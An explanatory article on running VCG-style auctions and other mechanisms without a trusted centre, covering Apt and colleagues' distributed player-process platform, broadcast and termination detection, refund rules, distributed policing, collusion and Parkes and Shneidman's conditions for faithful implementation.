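# Running a mechanism without a central authority: player processes, broadcast and collusion

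## What a mechanism is and what its central authority does

Mechanism design is a branch of economics that studies how to write the rules of a collective decision when each participant knows something the others do not and acts in its own interest. In an auction, for example, the seller may want the item to go to whoever values it most, but only the bidders know what it is worth to them, and they will misstate it if that gets them a better deal. Some economists call the field inverse game theory, because game theorists work out how people will play a given game, while mechanism designers start with the result they want and look for a game whose players will bring it about. The same methods apply to buying routes through a computer network or dividing tasks among machines with different owners.

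In the classical theory, a trusted centre runs the rules of a mechanism. The centre is an agent of the designer who honestly collects the participants' reports, works out the result and carries it out. Participants on a network may have no such agent and may have to do this work themselves. How much that changes depends on what the centre did for them. A small auction shows what the centre does. It has one item and four players, A, B, C and D, who value the item at 10, 8, 5 and 3.

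### Types, decisions and payments

Economists call a player's private information its type. Here the type is mostly how much the player values each possible outcome, so A's type is the number 10. Apt, Arbab and Ma (2007), in *A System for Distributed Mechanisms*, describe the classical arrangement as follows. Each player i learns its type θᵢ and then announces a type θ′ᵢ to the centre, which may not be its true type. The centre applies a decision rule f, which everyone knows in advance, to the announced types and obtains a decision d. It also computes a payment tᵢ for each player, and tells each player the decision and the payment. The player receives money if tᵢ is positive and owes money if it is negative.

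What player i gets out of this is its utility:

uᵢ = vᵢ(d, θᵢ) + tᵢ

Here vᵢ(d, θᵢ) is the value of decision d to a player whose true type is θᵢ. Utility of this form is quasi-linear, meaning that money adds to value one for one. The assumption is convenient but leaves out some real behaviour. For example, a firm that accepts a loss to hurt a competitor does not have quasi-linear utility, because it also cares about the competitor's result.

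A decision rule is efficient if it always picks the decision with the highest total value. In the example, the efficient decision is to give the item to A. Reaching that decision is difficult because the centre must rely on reports that the players choose. If the centre gives the item to the player with the highest report and charges nothing, every player will report a huge number. If it charges the winner's own bid, A has a reason to bid less than 10. A does not know that B's value is 8, so it may bid 7 and lose to B, who values the item less.

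### Groves payments and the VCG mechanism

William Vickrey's answer for a single item, published in 1961, was to let the highest bidder win at the second-highest bid. A wins and pays 8. Groves gave the general solution in 1973. The centre picks a decision d that maximises the total of the reported values, and sets player i's payment to

tᵢ = hᵢ(θ′₋ᵢ) + ∑ⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(d, θ′ⱼ)

The sum is the decision's total value to everyone except i, according to their reports. The term hᵢ can be any function of the others' reports, θ′₋ᵢ.

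With these payments the mechanism is strategyproof, meaning that a player does best by reporting its true type whatever the others report. The proof takes a few lines. Hold the others' reports fixed, true or false. If i's report leads the centre to decision d, then i's utility is

vᵢ(d, θᵢ) + ∑ⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(d, θ′ⱼ) + hᵢ(θ′₋ᵢ)

i's report cannot change the last term. The remaining terms add up to the total value of d, counted with i's true value and the others' reported values. When i reports truthfully, the centre maximises exactly this total, so it chooses the best decision for i. When i reports falsely, the centre maximises something else, and the decision it reaches can be no better for i.

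The function hᵢ settles who pays for all this. Suppose it is zero. Then A receives nothing, since A's having the item is worth nothing to the others, while B, C and D each receive 10, the value that A gets. Every player ends with a utility of 10, so their interests coincide perfectly, and the centre has handed out 30 to allocate an item worth 10. Clarke's version removes the deficit by subtracting from each player's payment the most the others could have achieved had that player stayed away:

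hᵢ(θ′₋ᵢ) = −max over d of ∑ⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(d, θ′ⱼ)

This is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. Each player pays the loss it causes the others. In this form the payment is never negative, so the centre needs no outside money. For the four players, it gives the following.

| Player | Value | Others' value under the decision | Others' best value without the player | Pays | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
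| A | 10 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

For a single item, the VCG mechanism is Vickrey's auction. If A reported 9 or 100, the outcome would be the same. If it reported 7, it would lose the item and its gain of 2. B could win by reporting 11, but it would then pay 10 for something it values at 8.

The formula applies to much more than auctions. Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, use it to buy a path through a network in which every link has its own owner and a cost that only the owner knows. The owner of each link on the cheapest route receives the cost of the cheapest route that avoids that link, minus the cost of the other links on the chosen route. Suppose the cheapest route has two links, costing 1 and 2, and the only alternative costs 5. The first link's owner receives 5 − 2 = 3 and the second's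 receives 5 − 1 = 4. To get honest reports, the buyer therefore pays 7 for a route whose true cost is 3.

They can also take a lot of computing. The centre must solve one maximisation to find the decision and another with each player left out in turn, so five in the auction above. This is trivial with one item, but the maximisation can be intractable when bidders bid on combinations of many items. Nisan and Ronen warn that replacing it with an approximate algorithm usually makes the mechanism untruthful.

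### The centre's four jobs

Outcome functions "do not spontaneously evaluate themselves on players' reports", as Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali (2008) put it in *Perfect Implementation of Normal-Form Mechanisms*. In the classical model, according to Shneidman and Parkes (2004) in *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes*, the centre collects the types without interference from other players, computes the outcome, reports it, and enforces it. Each job protects something, which is easiest to see by considering what could happen if a rival did the job instead.

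**Collecting.** *Distributed Games* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 1999) points out that the classical literature assumes, usually without saying so, that every player has a direct line to the centre. On a real network, a bid may travel through another bidder's machine, and that bidder can read it, destroy it or change it to the lowest possible bid. If B's bid reaches the centre only through A, A can replace B's bid of 8 with 0. The centre then sees 10, 0, 5 and 3, and A pays 5 instead of 8. The damage is worse if A's bid passes through B, because B can erase A's bid of 10 and win the item for 5, even though A values it more. In a single VCG auction with direct lines, reading other bids is harmless because a player's best report does not depend on what the others report. Players gain from being able to alter or suppress bids.

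Players can interfere with an auction before anyone bids. *Rationality and Self-Interest in Peer to Peer Networks* (Shneidman and Parkes, 2003) gives the example of an auctioneer on a large network who asks its three neighbours to pass on the announcement of an auction. The auctioneer receives only three bids, one from each neighbour, because none of them saw any reason to invite competition by passing the announcement on.

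**Computing.** *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms* (Parkes and Shneidman, 2004) observes that a bidder who computes the result of a second-price auction will want to understate the highest bid among the others, because this both raises its chance of winning and lowers its price. The Groves formula shows the problem in general form. The proof of strategyproofness requires that player i cannot influence hᵢ. In the VCG mechanism, hᵢ is the highest total value the others could achieve without i, so if i computes it, i will report the lowest value it can. A would report that B, C and D could achieve nothing without it, and would take the item for free.

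Splitting the central authority's work among the players does not automatically prevent cheating, because a player who only relays and updates a message can still change the price. Apt and colleagues describe bidders arranged in a ring who pass round a message holding the two highest bids so far. Suppose A comes last and bids 10, and the message arrives with 8 and 5. A should send on 10 and 8, but it can send on 10 and 1 and so pay 1 instead of 8.

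**Announcing.** Even when the computation is correct, the players learn the result only from whoever announces it. If B is the announcer and the bids are secret, B can declare itself the winner at a price of 5. A knows this is false, because a losing bid of 10 would have raised the price to 10, but it cannot prove to C and D that it bid 10. An announcer who isn't bidding can also have a stake in the result. Izmalkov and colleagues describe a player who bids 1,000 dollars and is told that it has won at 999. The player cannot tell whether anybody bid 999, and an auctioneer on commission has good reason to invent the bid.

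The suspicion alone can do harm. If A expects the price to land just under its own bid, it will bid below 10, and if it bids below 8, the item goes to B. Opening all the bids in public would let everyone check the result, but it would also reveal everyone's value, and a bidder who minds this may misreport to hide it. A trusted centre avoids both problems because it keeps the bids private and the players believe its announcement.

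**Enforcing.** Somebody must hand over the item and make A pay. If B were in charge of this, B could take A's 8 and keep the item too. Enforcement also keeps the bids honest. B's overbid of 11 is a mistake only because the centre will make B pay 10. With nobody in charge, the auction would fail at the bidding stage, because bidders who can refuse to pay lose nothing by overbidding.

Of the four jobs, this looks the hardest to give to the players, since a network of computers can agree that A owes 8 without any money moving. Shneidman and Parkes note in their 2004 paper that carrying out an outcome must itself be in each player's interest. The routing system they build there still relies on a trusted bank to impose penalties.

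### Mechanisms without a centre

Computer scientists took up mechanism design because the machines on the internet that carry out an algorithm belong to different owners. Economists already required honest reports. Nisan and Ronen also required that a computer be able to find the outcome and the payments in reasonable time, but they kept a central mechanism and deliberately set aside how a distributed system might compute it. Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and Shenker took up that problem, later called distributed algorithmic mechanism design, in *Sharing the Cost of Multicast Transmissions* (2001). Multicast sends one transmission to many receivers through a branching tree of links, and they studied how many messages each link must carry to work out who pays what. One of their two cost-sharing rules needs only two per link. In *A BGP-based mechanism for lowest-cost routing*, Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou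 and colleagues (2005) extended the protocol by which the internet's separately run networks exchange routes, so that the networks themselves compute VCG prices for carrying one another's traffic. These networks therefore calculate the prices they collect, whereas the multicast users supplied the inputs but did not control the nodes that did the computing. The routing paper only partly resolves its closing question of whether anything would stop a network from running a different algorithm that computes prices more favourable to itself.

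Shneidman and Parkes built that question into the definition of a mechanism. Their distributed mechanism has three parts, written (g, Σ, sᵐ). The strategy space Σ contains everything each player could do on the network. The suggested strategy sᵐ is what the designer would like each player to do, in practice a program that fixes an action for every situation the player may meet. The outcome rule g assigns an outcome to whatever the players actually do. A centralised mechanism is the special case in which a player can only report a type.

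For the auction, the suggested strategy might be to send your value to the other three players, wait for theirs, find the two highest, and announce the winner and the price. The strategy space is far larger than the set of reports a player could make to a centre. A can send 10 to B and 6 to C, which matches no such report. It can also keep silent, garble a message it was supposed to pass on, or deliberately miscalculate. The designer can limit the messages A can send but cannot control what A's program does internally.

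The designer's hope is that no player wants to leave the suggested strategy. The standard that Shneidman and Parkes adopt is the ex post Nash equilibrium. A strategy profile s* is one if, for every player i, every alternative strategy s′ᵢ and every combination of types θ,

uᵢ(g(s*(θ)); θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(g(s′ᵢ(θᵢ), s*₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)); θᵢ)

In words, if the others follow their strategies, player i cannot gain by deviating from its own, even if it knows all their types. When the suggested strategies form such an equilibrium, the mechanism is a faithful implementation. How a designer can give players an incentive to report, relay and compute faithfully is a separate question.

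This is weaker than strategyproofness, where telling the truth is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do. Strategyproofness is hard to keep once the players run the mechanism. A's best report is 10 because the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the other three have altered their programs so that the winner pays its own bid, and they can enforce that result, A would do better to report a little over 8. With a centre, the other players could misbehave only by making false reports, which the Groves proof covers. Without one, they can also change the rules, and no report is best under every possible set of rules.

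Izmalkov and colleagues use a deliberately extreme auction to show the same thing about announcing the outcome. All the bids go privately to two of the players, A and B, who then simultaneously declare the winner and the price. If their declarations match, the sale goes ahead, and if they differ, nobody gets the item and everyone pays a fine. If B will honestly declare that A wins at 8, A should declare the same. But if B will declare that B wins at 5, A's best reply is still to match, since losing the item is better than losing it and paying a fine. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy, and it is not the only equilibrium.

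Ex post Nash equilibrium requires much less of players than an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which here would require each of them to know the others' private information. Each player must still expect the others to be rational and to follow the program. Shneidman and Parkes add two assumptions. The first is that an indifferent player will do as suggested, which is important in the example because D gets nothing whether or not it cooperates. The second is that, where there are several equilibria, some users will simply run the software they are given, and this will hold the rest to the intended equilibrium. That seems reasonable for ordinary software, but less so when the item is valuable enough for a bidder to hire a programmer. The definition of ex post Nash equilibrium also covers only a player who deviates alone, so it does not cover A and B agreeing on a false declaration.

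Parkes and Shneidman use the revelation principle, the result that a designer loses nothing by considering only mechanisms in which players report their types truthfully, to show a limit on what players can achieve without a centre. For any protocol whose suggested strategy is an ex post Nash equilibrium, a centre could ask the players for their types and run the protocol on their behalf. Reporting a false type would amount to following another type's strategy, which never makes a player better off, whatever types the others report. The centre's version is therefore strategyproof, so a trusted centre with a strategyproof mechanism can choose outcomes in any way that the players can among themselves in this kind of equilibrium.

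## Running an auction on the players' own processes

A group of players may have no one they all trust to act as the centre. Apt and colleagues built a system in Java for such groups, and knew of no earlier working implementation of a distributed mechanism. Each player has a player process, a program that sends the player's type to the others over the network, collects their types, and computes the outcome and the payments. Suppose A, B, C and D use the system to decide who gets an item they value at 10, 8, 5 and 3 respectively.

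### Joining the auction

The system is open, so nobody has to know in advance who will take part. Somebody starts a program called the game server and publishes its address, and A's process presents its credentials there. If the game server accepts them, it sends back an authorisation key, the name of the local registry where A must sign in, and the address of a communication server, which connects pairs of machines that request a link to each other. A local registry admits the players of one region, such as a country, a city or an internet domain. It checks that A belongs to the region and that the auction's conditions are met, such as a deadline or a minimum number of players. It then gives A's process the address of a gateway, a machine that forwards messages.

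Gateways and registries connect to one another, so any player can send a message to any other even though neither has the other's address. Setting a deadline is complicated because a network has no common clock. Apt and colleagues tied the deadline to a global clock in a 2010 version, but the final text uses a clock in the player's own region. A registry whose clock runs slow will therefore admit players whom another registry would turn away.

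The software consists of layers, each of which communicates only with the layers next to it.

| Layer, from the top | What it does |
|---|---|
| Player interface | Lets the player register, enter a type and see the result |
| Player process | Computes the decision and the payments |
| High Level Communication | Handles registration and broadcast, and controls when a process may send and receive |
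| Back To The Future | Detects that a phase has ended and whether a process failed during it |
| Low Level Communication | Sends a message to a single process, and returns it to the sender if that process has gone |

The bottom two layers take about 9,000 lines of code and everything above them about 4,000. Only the player process layer contains anything about auctions. The programmers added just 60 lines to turn the platform into a Vickrey auction, so nearly all the code is for delivering messages and detecting when they have arrived.

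### Broadcasting the types

Once A's process has registered, it broadcasts its type, 10. It hands the message to its local registry, which sends it to all the other players. The system guarantees that every registered player will eventually receive the message, but it sets no limit on how long this takes, and messages may arrive in any order.

The bidders could instead pass the auction from hand to hand, as in the ring where A, bidding last, rewrites the second of the two bids in the message. That scheme comes from a textbook chapter by Feigenbaum, Schapira and Shenker (2011). How much a cheat can gain depends on where it sits:

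- **Order C, B, A, D.** A receives 8 and 5 and sends 10 and 1 instead of 10 and 8. D then puts its own 3 in place of the 1, so A pays 3.
- **Order D, C, A, B.** If A sends 10 and 1, B puts in its 8 and A gains nothing. But B is now last. If A has honestly sent 10 and 5, B can send 11 and 1, and gets an item it values at 8 for a price of 1.

A player that cheats can erase only the bids made earlier in the ring. Later players cannot detect this, because the message contains only two numbers and no record of where they came from.

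In Apt and colleagues' system, no message to or from one player passes through another player's process, so A never handles B's bid on its way to C. Each process also receives all four bids and finds the second-highest itself, so it doesn't rely on a rival's figure.

The auction also depends on when a process can read the other bids. When a process registers, the registry loads a "locking policy" that blocks it from receiving anything until it has sent its own type. This matters because the proof that the Vickrey auction is strategyproof holds the other players' reports fixed. If B can read A's bid before choosing its own, A's bid may change B's.

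Suppose A bids first, and each later player bids its true value if that would put it in the lead and otherwise bids 1 less than the leader. If A bids 10, B bids 9 and A pays 9. If A bids 8.5, B bids 7.5 and A pays 7.5, so A does better by understating its value. B loses nothing by doing this, since it wasn't going to win. Apt and Markakis (2008), in *Optimal Strategies in Sequential Bidding*, use an example of this kind to prove that when players announce their bids in turn, only the last has a dominant strategy.

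The lock is in the High Level Communication layer, which runs on the gateways, so A cannot remove it by altering its own process. But it covers only one process at a time, so D could send its type, read the others' types and phone A with them before A has bid. One person could also register two processes and use what the first receives to choose the second's bid. Apt and colleagues left bidding under false names to later work.

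A different locking policy makes the players bid in a fixed order. Process j can receive types only from lower-numbered processes, and it can't broadcast until it has all j − 1 of them. Players without a seller may want this. Apt and Markakis show that a player who sees a bid higher than its own value can bid 0 without losing anything, provided that the later players don't react, and this lowers the price for the winner. If A goes first and the other three then bid 0, A gets the item for nothing and the group keeps the whole value of 10. If the order is D, C, B, A, no player sees a bid higher than its own value, so A still pays 8.

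### Telling when every type has arrived

After sending its bid, C's process has to wait for the other bids, but it can't determine how long to wait. It has no list of players, so it can't distinguish a late bid from one that doesn't exist. If it stopped waiting before B's 8 arrived, it would compute that A owes 5, and its results would differ from everyone else's.

Computer scientists call this problem distributed termination detection. Peri and Mittal, in *Improving the Efficacy of a Termination Detection Algorithm*, define a computation as terminated when all processes are passive and all channels are empty. A passive process is one that will do nothing more unless a message reaches it. Detection is difficult because no single process can observe this state directly.

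Safra's algorithm, a classic solution, sends a token round a logical ring of the processes. As Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman (2026) describe it in *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm*, only a passive process forwards the token, and a counter in the token tracks the number of messages sent minus the number received. In the auction, each process sends its bid to three others, for 12 messages in total. If only B's bid to C hasn't arrived, the token comes back with its counter at 12 − 11 = 1 and has to go round again. When the counter comes back at 0, every bid has arrived.

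A total of zero is conclusive here because each process sends its bid before passing on the token and sends nothing afterwards. In other computations, a process may send a message in response to one it receives, even after passing on the token. If the receiver counts that message before the token arrives, the total will be wrong. Safra's algorithm therefore also checks whether any process has received a message since the token's last visit and, if so, repeats the round.

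The simple count fails if a process crashes. If D's process crashes before it sends its bid, the other three send 9 messages in total but receive only 6, so the counter stays at 3. Fokkink and colleagues solve this by keeping a separate counter for each process, so that the remaining processes can discard the counts that concern D.

The auction platform uses its own algorithm, which shares the name Back To The Future with the layer that contains it. In *A Distributed Platform for Mechanism Design*, Apt, Arbab and Ma (2008) explain that one process starts waves of tokens and that no other process can tell which process started them. The method, set out in *Back To The Future*, uses the histories of messages, which each process can evaluate locally, to derive the messages' futures, which are a property of the whole system.

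The programmer of an auction implements all this as a short loop. The process requests the next message and receives either a message, which it stores, or a signal that the phase is over. After that signal, it has every type, so it can count the players and put their names in the same order as every other process. The platform ends every phase this way, so no process starts computing payments while another is still waiting for bids.

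### Who pays whom

All four processes now hold the same four bids and apply the same published rule, so each computes that A wins at a price of 8. In an ordinary auction the 8 would go to the seller, but here there is no seller. The players only want to settle who gets something, so any money that leaves the group is a loss to them. Cavallo's *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* gives the example of housemates who own a car together and must decide who has it on Friday night.

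Sharing the 8 equally would give each player 2, but it would also give B a reason to lie. Bidding 9.9 would raise the price to 9.9 and B's share to nearly 2.5. Cavallo's rule avoids this by making each player's refund depend only on the other players' bids. With n players, each receives 1/n of the second-highest bid among the others. Groves payments can include any term that a player's own report cannot affect, so the auction stays strategyproof. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Guo, Markakis and colleagues, 2012) notes that Bailey had found the same rule for such auctions in 1997.

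| Player | Bid | Second-highest bid among the others | Refund | Price owed | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 1.25 | 8 | −6.75 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 1.25 | 0 | +1.25 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| D | 3 | 8 | 2 | 0 | +2 |

The refunds total 6.5, which leaves 1.5 of the price. In general the remainder is 2/n times the gap between the second and third bids, here 2/4 × 3, so it shrinks as more players join. It would be zero if C also valued the item at 8. The four players have a total utility of 8.5, compared with 2 under the plain VCG mechanism. Guo and colleagues prove that no other Groves mechanism that avoids a deficit leaves the group at least as well off as this one for every set of bids and better off for some.

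The balances alone don't determine who pays whom, so Apt and colleagues use a simple algorithm to decide. They call the result a reduced tax scheme because it lists only payments that aren't zero. Each process puts the players who owe money on one list and the players who are due money on another, and takes the first name from each. The debtor pays the other player the smaller of what it owes and what the other is due. A player whose balance is settled drops out, and the next name on that list takes its place. Once either list runs out, any remaining debts or claims are settled with a process called the tax collector.

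| Step | A still owes | First player still due money | A pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.75 | B, due 1.25 | 1.25 to B |
| 2 | 5.5 | C, due 2 | 2 to C |
| 3 | 3.5 | D, due 2 | 2 to D |
| 4 | 1.5 | nobody | 1.5 to the tax collector |

Each payment settles at least one player, so there are never more payments than players with a balance. The order of the names affects only who pays whom. Suppose players P and Q owe 6 and 4, while R and S are due 5 and 3. Whichever of P and Q comes second pays the remaining 2 to the tax collector. Every process must use the same order, or two honest processes would produce different schemes.

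The process then sends the scheme to everyone who pays or receives money, and only the decision to everyone else. Before computing anything, it checks whether another process has already sent a result, and if so accepts it. The fastest process therefore does the work for all, but it also acts temporarily as an unsupervised centre. If A's process finishes first and falsely announces that A wins and owes nothing, the others will skip their own calculation and won't detect the false result.

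The tax collector only adds up what players report they owe and broadcasts the total. In an earlier system that arranges the players in a tree, a bank also computed the taxes. Some mechanisms need no collector because their payments cancel out. Others run at a loss. When the mechanism buys a route through a network, for example, the owners of the chosen links submit claims to the collector, which adds them up, and somebody outside the platform has to provide the money.

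### Distributed policing

Apt and colleagues assume that the player processes run on machines that their owners can tamper with. Player A, for example, might alter its process to send the true tax scheme to B and a false one to C and D. B would then consider A honest, but C and D wouldn't.

In the policing variant, every process computes the result itself, without first checking whether another has done so, and sends it only to its local registry. The registry accepts only one scheme from each process in each phase. It passes the scheme on to all the players named in it and the decision to the rest. Each process compares the schemes it receives with its own and lists the processes whose schemes match. Because A can no longer send different versions, B, C and D arrive at the same list, and each can rely on the others having it too. They can then rerun the auction without A, in which case B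 wins the item at a price of 5 before refunds.

This detects false calculations but does not prove that a player gains nothing by cheating. Part of such a proof looks easy. If the other three follow the program, a false scheme from A has no effect, because each of them has its own. A can only lose, because being excluded means giving up a utility of 3.25. But honesty in this system means sending a true tax scheme, and A can do that and then not pay the 6.75, because nothing on the platform forces it to. The paper contains no theorem that following the program is an equilibrium. Parkes and Shneidman prove such a theorem for a scheme in which several players do the same calculation, but they rely on a centre that recomputes any disputed result and imposes a punishment larger than anything the cheat could gain.

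*A Distributed Auctioneer for Resource Allocation in Decentralized Systems* (Khan, Vilaça and colleagues, 2016) describes a later system in which sellers of internet bandwidth run the auction jointly, without a central auctioneer. Bidders send their bids to every seller, and the sellers first agree on the list of bids. To guard against coalitions of up to k sellers, more than k sellers carry out each step of the calculation, and the auction is void if their results differ. Such a coalition can therefore void the auction, which leaves every seller with no earnings from it, but it can't make the honest sellers accept a different result. Khan and colleagues prove that, with enough sellers, no such coalition gains by deviating. They still assume an outside mechanism that cancels void auctions and enforces valid ones.

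The argument depends on the participants preferring a sale to no sale. If four bidders ran a plain Vickrey auction this way, B, C and D would not have that preference, because they would get 0 either way and could wreck the sale without losing anything. With the refunds, each of them would lose at least 1.25 by wrecking the sale.

### Crashes and repeated rounds

A process may also fail without any dishonest intent. If it crashes before sending its type, the other players learn of this from its registry. After a deadline, each registry tells them which of its registered processes have sent nothing, and the rest carry on without those processes. If D's process crashes, A still wins at 8, but each player's refund becomes a third of the second-highest bid among the others. A and B get 1.67 each, C gets 2.67, and the tax collector gets 2.

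When a bid is missing, the registry cannot distinguish a crash from a slow connection or an attack on the connection, so A could remove B from the auction by blocking B's messages until the deadline.

If a player crashes after the types have been broadcast, the consequences depend on the mechanism. When players sell links in a network, the others can usually choose another route. A crash is harder to handle in a public project. Suppose the four players are considering a bridge that costs 24 and is worth 10, 8, 5 and 3 to them. The total of 26 exceeds the cost, so the bridge goes ahead and each pays 6. If A's process then crashes, the remaining value of 16 doesn't cover the cost, and the others must start again or give up. The platform reports the failure, and whoever wrote the application decides how to respond. That decision affects incentives, because a player can pretend to crash. For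 example, if B overbids at 11 in an auction and finds that it must pay 10, it can escape a loss by pretending to crash.

The platform can also hold several auctions in a row, with different players in each. The processes stay in place and repeat the steps, starting with entering a type. They also send each result to the registries, which can enforce rules across rounds, such as a limit of one item per buyer.

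A mechanism that is strategyproof in one round may not be strategyproof over several. For example, two identical items are sold in two successive plain Vickrey auctions, and each player can win only one. If everyone bids honestly, A gets the first item at 8 and B gets the second at 5. If A instead bids 0 in the first round, B wins the first item and A gets the second at 5, which raises A's utility from 2 to 5. The barriers between rounds keep the messages in order but do not prevent this.

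### The mechanisms that ran on it

Apt and colleagues implemented the Vickrey auction with and without refunds, the VCG mechanism for public projects, two auctions of several items, and the purchase of a route through a network, all of which are Groves mechanisms. In the first multi-item auction, each player can receive at most one item, and in the second, each player wants one particular run of consecutive items. They also implemented a public project mechanism in which the players report in turn.

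The last mechanism, due to Walker, is for goods that can be produced in any quantity, such as the area of grass in a city. The players are arranged in a ring, so player i has neighbours i − 1 and i + 1. Each player i reports a number xᵢ, the players produce a quantity equal to the sum of these numbers, and player i receives (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁) times that sum. The payments add up to zero, so the tax collector has nothing to collect. Apt and colleagues wrote in 2008 that this mechanism works in a Nash equilibrium, and their final text makes the stronger claim that it works in an ex post Nash equilibrium. The earlier description seems better, because a player's best number depends on the others' numbers, which the player can't predict without knowing what the good is worth to them.

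One run, reported in detail, used three PCs at three Dutch research institutions and had three items for sale. Five players registered in time, and a registry turned away a sixth who came late. The bids were 20 for items 1 and 2 together, 50 for item 3, 32 for item 2, 60 for items 2 and 3 together, and 19 for item 1. The best allocation sells the items separately, for a total value of 101. The winners of items 3, 2 and 1 owed the tax collector 28, 10 and 0. The winner of item 3 owed 28 because the other players could have achieved 79 (60 + 19) without the bid of 50, but got 51 (32 + 19) with it.

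This shows that the software works, but five bidders are too few to show much about larger auctions. Every process receives every player's bid, so the number of bids in transit grows with the square of the number of players, from 12 with four players to almost a million with a thousand. Policing adds a second wave of messages. *Designing Local Distributed Mechanisms* (2024) instead aims to design mechanisms that fast distributed algorithms can run.

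### How much central authority is left

Apt and colleagues describe their system as having no central authority. This is accurate for the calculation, since no single party works out the winner or the payments and any player can check the result. It is less accurate for the centre's other three jobs.

| Job | Who does it | What the players must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting types | Registries and gateways | That they deliver each type unchanged, to everyone, and apply the locks |
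| Computing | Every player process | Their own copy of the program |
| Announcing | Every process, through its registry | That the registry sends everyone the same result |
| Enforcing | Nobody, though the tax collector adds up what players report | That the others will pay |

The designers explicitly assume that the communications network, the gateways and the registries all run on secure machines. The players also depend on the game server, which decides who may enter, and on the communication server, which connects them. Each mechanism has only one game server, so a dishonest operator could save A money by refusing to let B in.

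Each registry handles only its own players' messages and doesn't need to be programmed with the auction's rules. A corrupt registry could still hold back B's bid until the deadline and report a crash, or let A read the other bids before A sends its own. Dividing the centre's work among several registries limits what any one operator can do, but gives the players more operators to trust. The broadcast has the same weakness, because the processes all compute the same result only if they all receive the same types, and the players rely on the registries to guarantee this.

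The players also give up the privacy that a trusted centre offered. Everyone learns everyone's type, so B, C and D all find out that A would have paid up to 10, which they can use the next time they meet. Apt and colleagues suggest that players could exchange encryption keys and use aliases. However, in their proposal the players exchange keys while sending their types, so the encryption protects only later messages. Encryption also makes policing harder, because if A encrypts its tax scheme separately for each recipient, the registry cannot check whether the copies match.

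Finally, the designers assume that the players do not collude, and Apt and colleagues point out that all the work they cite assumes the same. Policing depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose A, B and C alter their processes to produce a scheme in which A pays 2.5 to B and 3 to C, and nothing to D or the tax collector. A saves 1.25, B gains 1.25 and C gains 1, at the expense of D and the collector. D's process lists the other three as dishonest, and their processes list D. The registries deliver all four schemes faithfully, but they don't compute the result themselves and cannot be used to determine which group is right.

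## Giving players a reason to compute honestly

In the system that Apt and colleagues built, the other players can detect a false calculation by A, but nobody has proved that A loses by making one. Parkes and Shneidman looked for arrangements in which a player provably gains nothing by miscalculating. They began with an easier setting than a network of player processes. A centre still chooses and enforces the final outcome, and every player can send it messages that no rival can interfere with. The centre passes as much of the computing as it can to the players, because with many items or players the work can be too much for one machine.

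### Revealing, relaying and computing

Nobody can watch what a program does inside its owner's machine, so Parkes and Shneidman classify only a player's outward actions, which are the messages it sends.

A message-passing action forwards another player's message unchanged. An information-revelation action only discloses information about the sender's type, and any departure from it must have the same effect as honest play by a player of some other type. C's bid of 5 qualifies, because if C sends 7 instead, it does exactly what an honest player with a value of 7 would do. Any other kind of message is a computational action, which usually carries the result of a calculation. Suppose C's program must report how much B, C and D could achieve without A. The answer is 8, because B values the item at 8. No honest player would report 6, whatever its own value.

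The test also prevents a designer from disguising computation as a question. An instruction such as "solve problem 1 if your value is high and problem 2 if it is low" does reveal the player's type, but the player can also give a wrong solution, which is not a correct response for any type.

Each kind of action has a matching property. A mechanism is incentive compatible if no player gains by deviating in what it reveals, communication compatible if no player gains by deviating in what it passes on, and algorithm compatible if no player gains by deviating in what it computes. A faithful implementation needs all three, and they must hold in the same equilibrium. (Where rivals relay each other's messages and neighbours check each other's work, designers use stronger versions, which must hold whatever else the same player does.)

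### When A helps to set its own price

The simplest way to distribute the VCG mechanism is to keep its rules and divide its calculations among the players. The players send their types to the centre, which broadcasts them. The players then search together for the decision with the highest total value, first with everyone included and then with each player left out in turn. For each problem, the centre adopts the best suggestion it receives.

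This gives every player a reason to sabotage part of the work. A again wants to report that the others could achieve 0 without it, not 8, which would raise its utility from 2 to 10. The centre would notice this at once with one item and four bids, but with hundreds of items and bids on combinations of them, A can report too low a value without lying, just by searching badly. The centre can't tell a poor search from a hard problem.

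A has no such motive in the search that includes everyone, because its utility there rises with the total value of the decision. The temptation comes entirely from Clarke's term, which charges A for the value the others could have obtained without it. Parkes and Shneidman's first theorem therefore drops that term. With plain Groves payments, which give each player the value that the others get from the decision, any distributed search is a faithful implementation. If C hides the option of giving the item to A, for example, the item goes to B, and the payment C receives falls from 10 to 8.

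This brings back the deficit of 30 that Clarke's term removed. The mechanism also depends on the bids going straight to the centre. If B could change A's bid to 100 on the way, B would receive 100.

### Taking the price out of the payer's hands

The partition principle keeps Clarke's charge but prevents the player who pays it from influencing it. Parkes and Shneidman prove that a distributed VCG mechanism is a faithful implementation if, for every player i, the centre can find the best decision without i, whatever i does. Player i then cannot change the charge, and the rest of its utility is the total value of the chosen decision. Misreporting or miscalculating can only lower that value. In the auction, B, C and D work out the 8 without A.

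One of several ways to divide the work like this is to have each player look only for decisions that give something to itself, with the centre ignoring its other suggestions. For example, A proposes that it wins, at a value of 10, and B proposes that it wins, at a value of 8. The centre chooses the best proposal, here A's, and uses the best proposal from the other players as A's price. This is just bidding when there is one item, but with many items each player has to do real work to find the best allocation in which it wins something, and the centre only has to compare the answers.

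In another version, the centre keeps a public board with the best solution so far to each problem and replaces it only with a better one. Player A can post bad solutions to the problem that leaves A out, but they never replace better ones. The centre closes that problem when everyone except A reports that it is solved.

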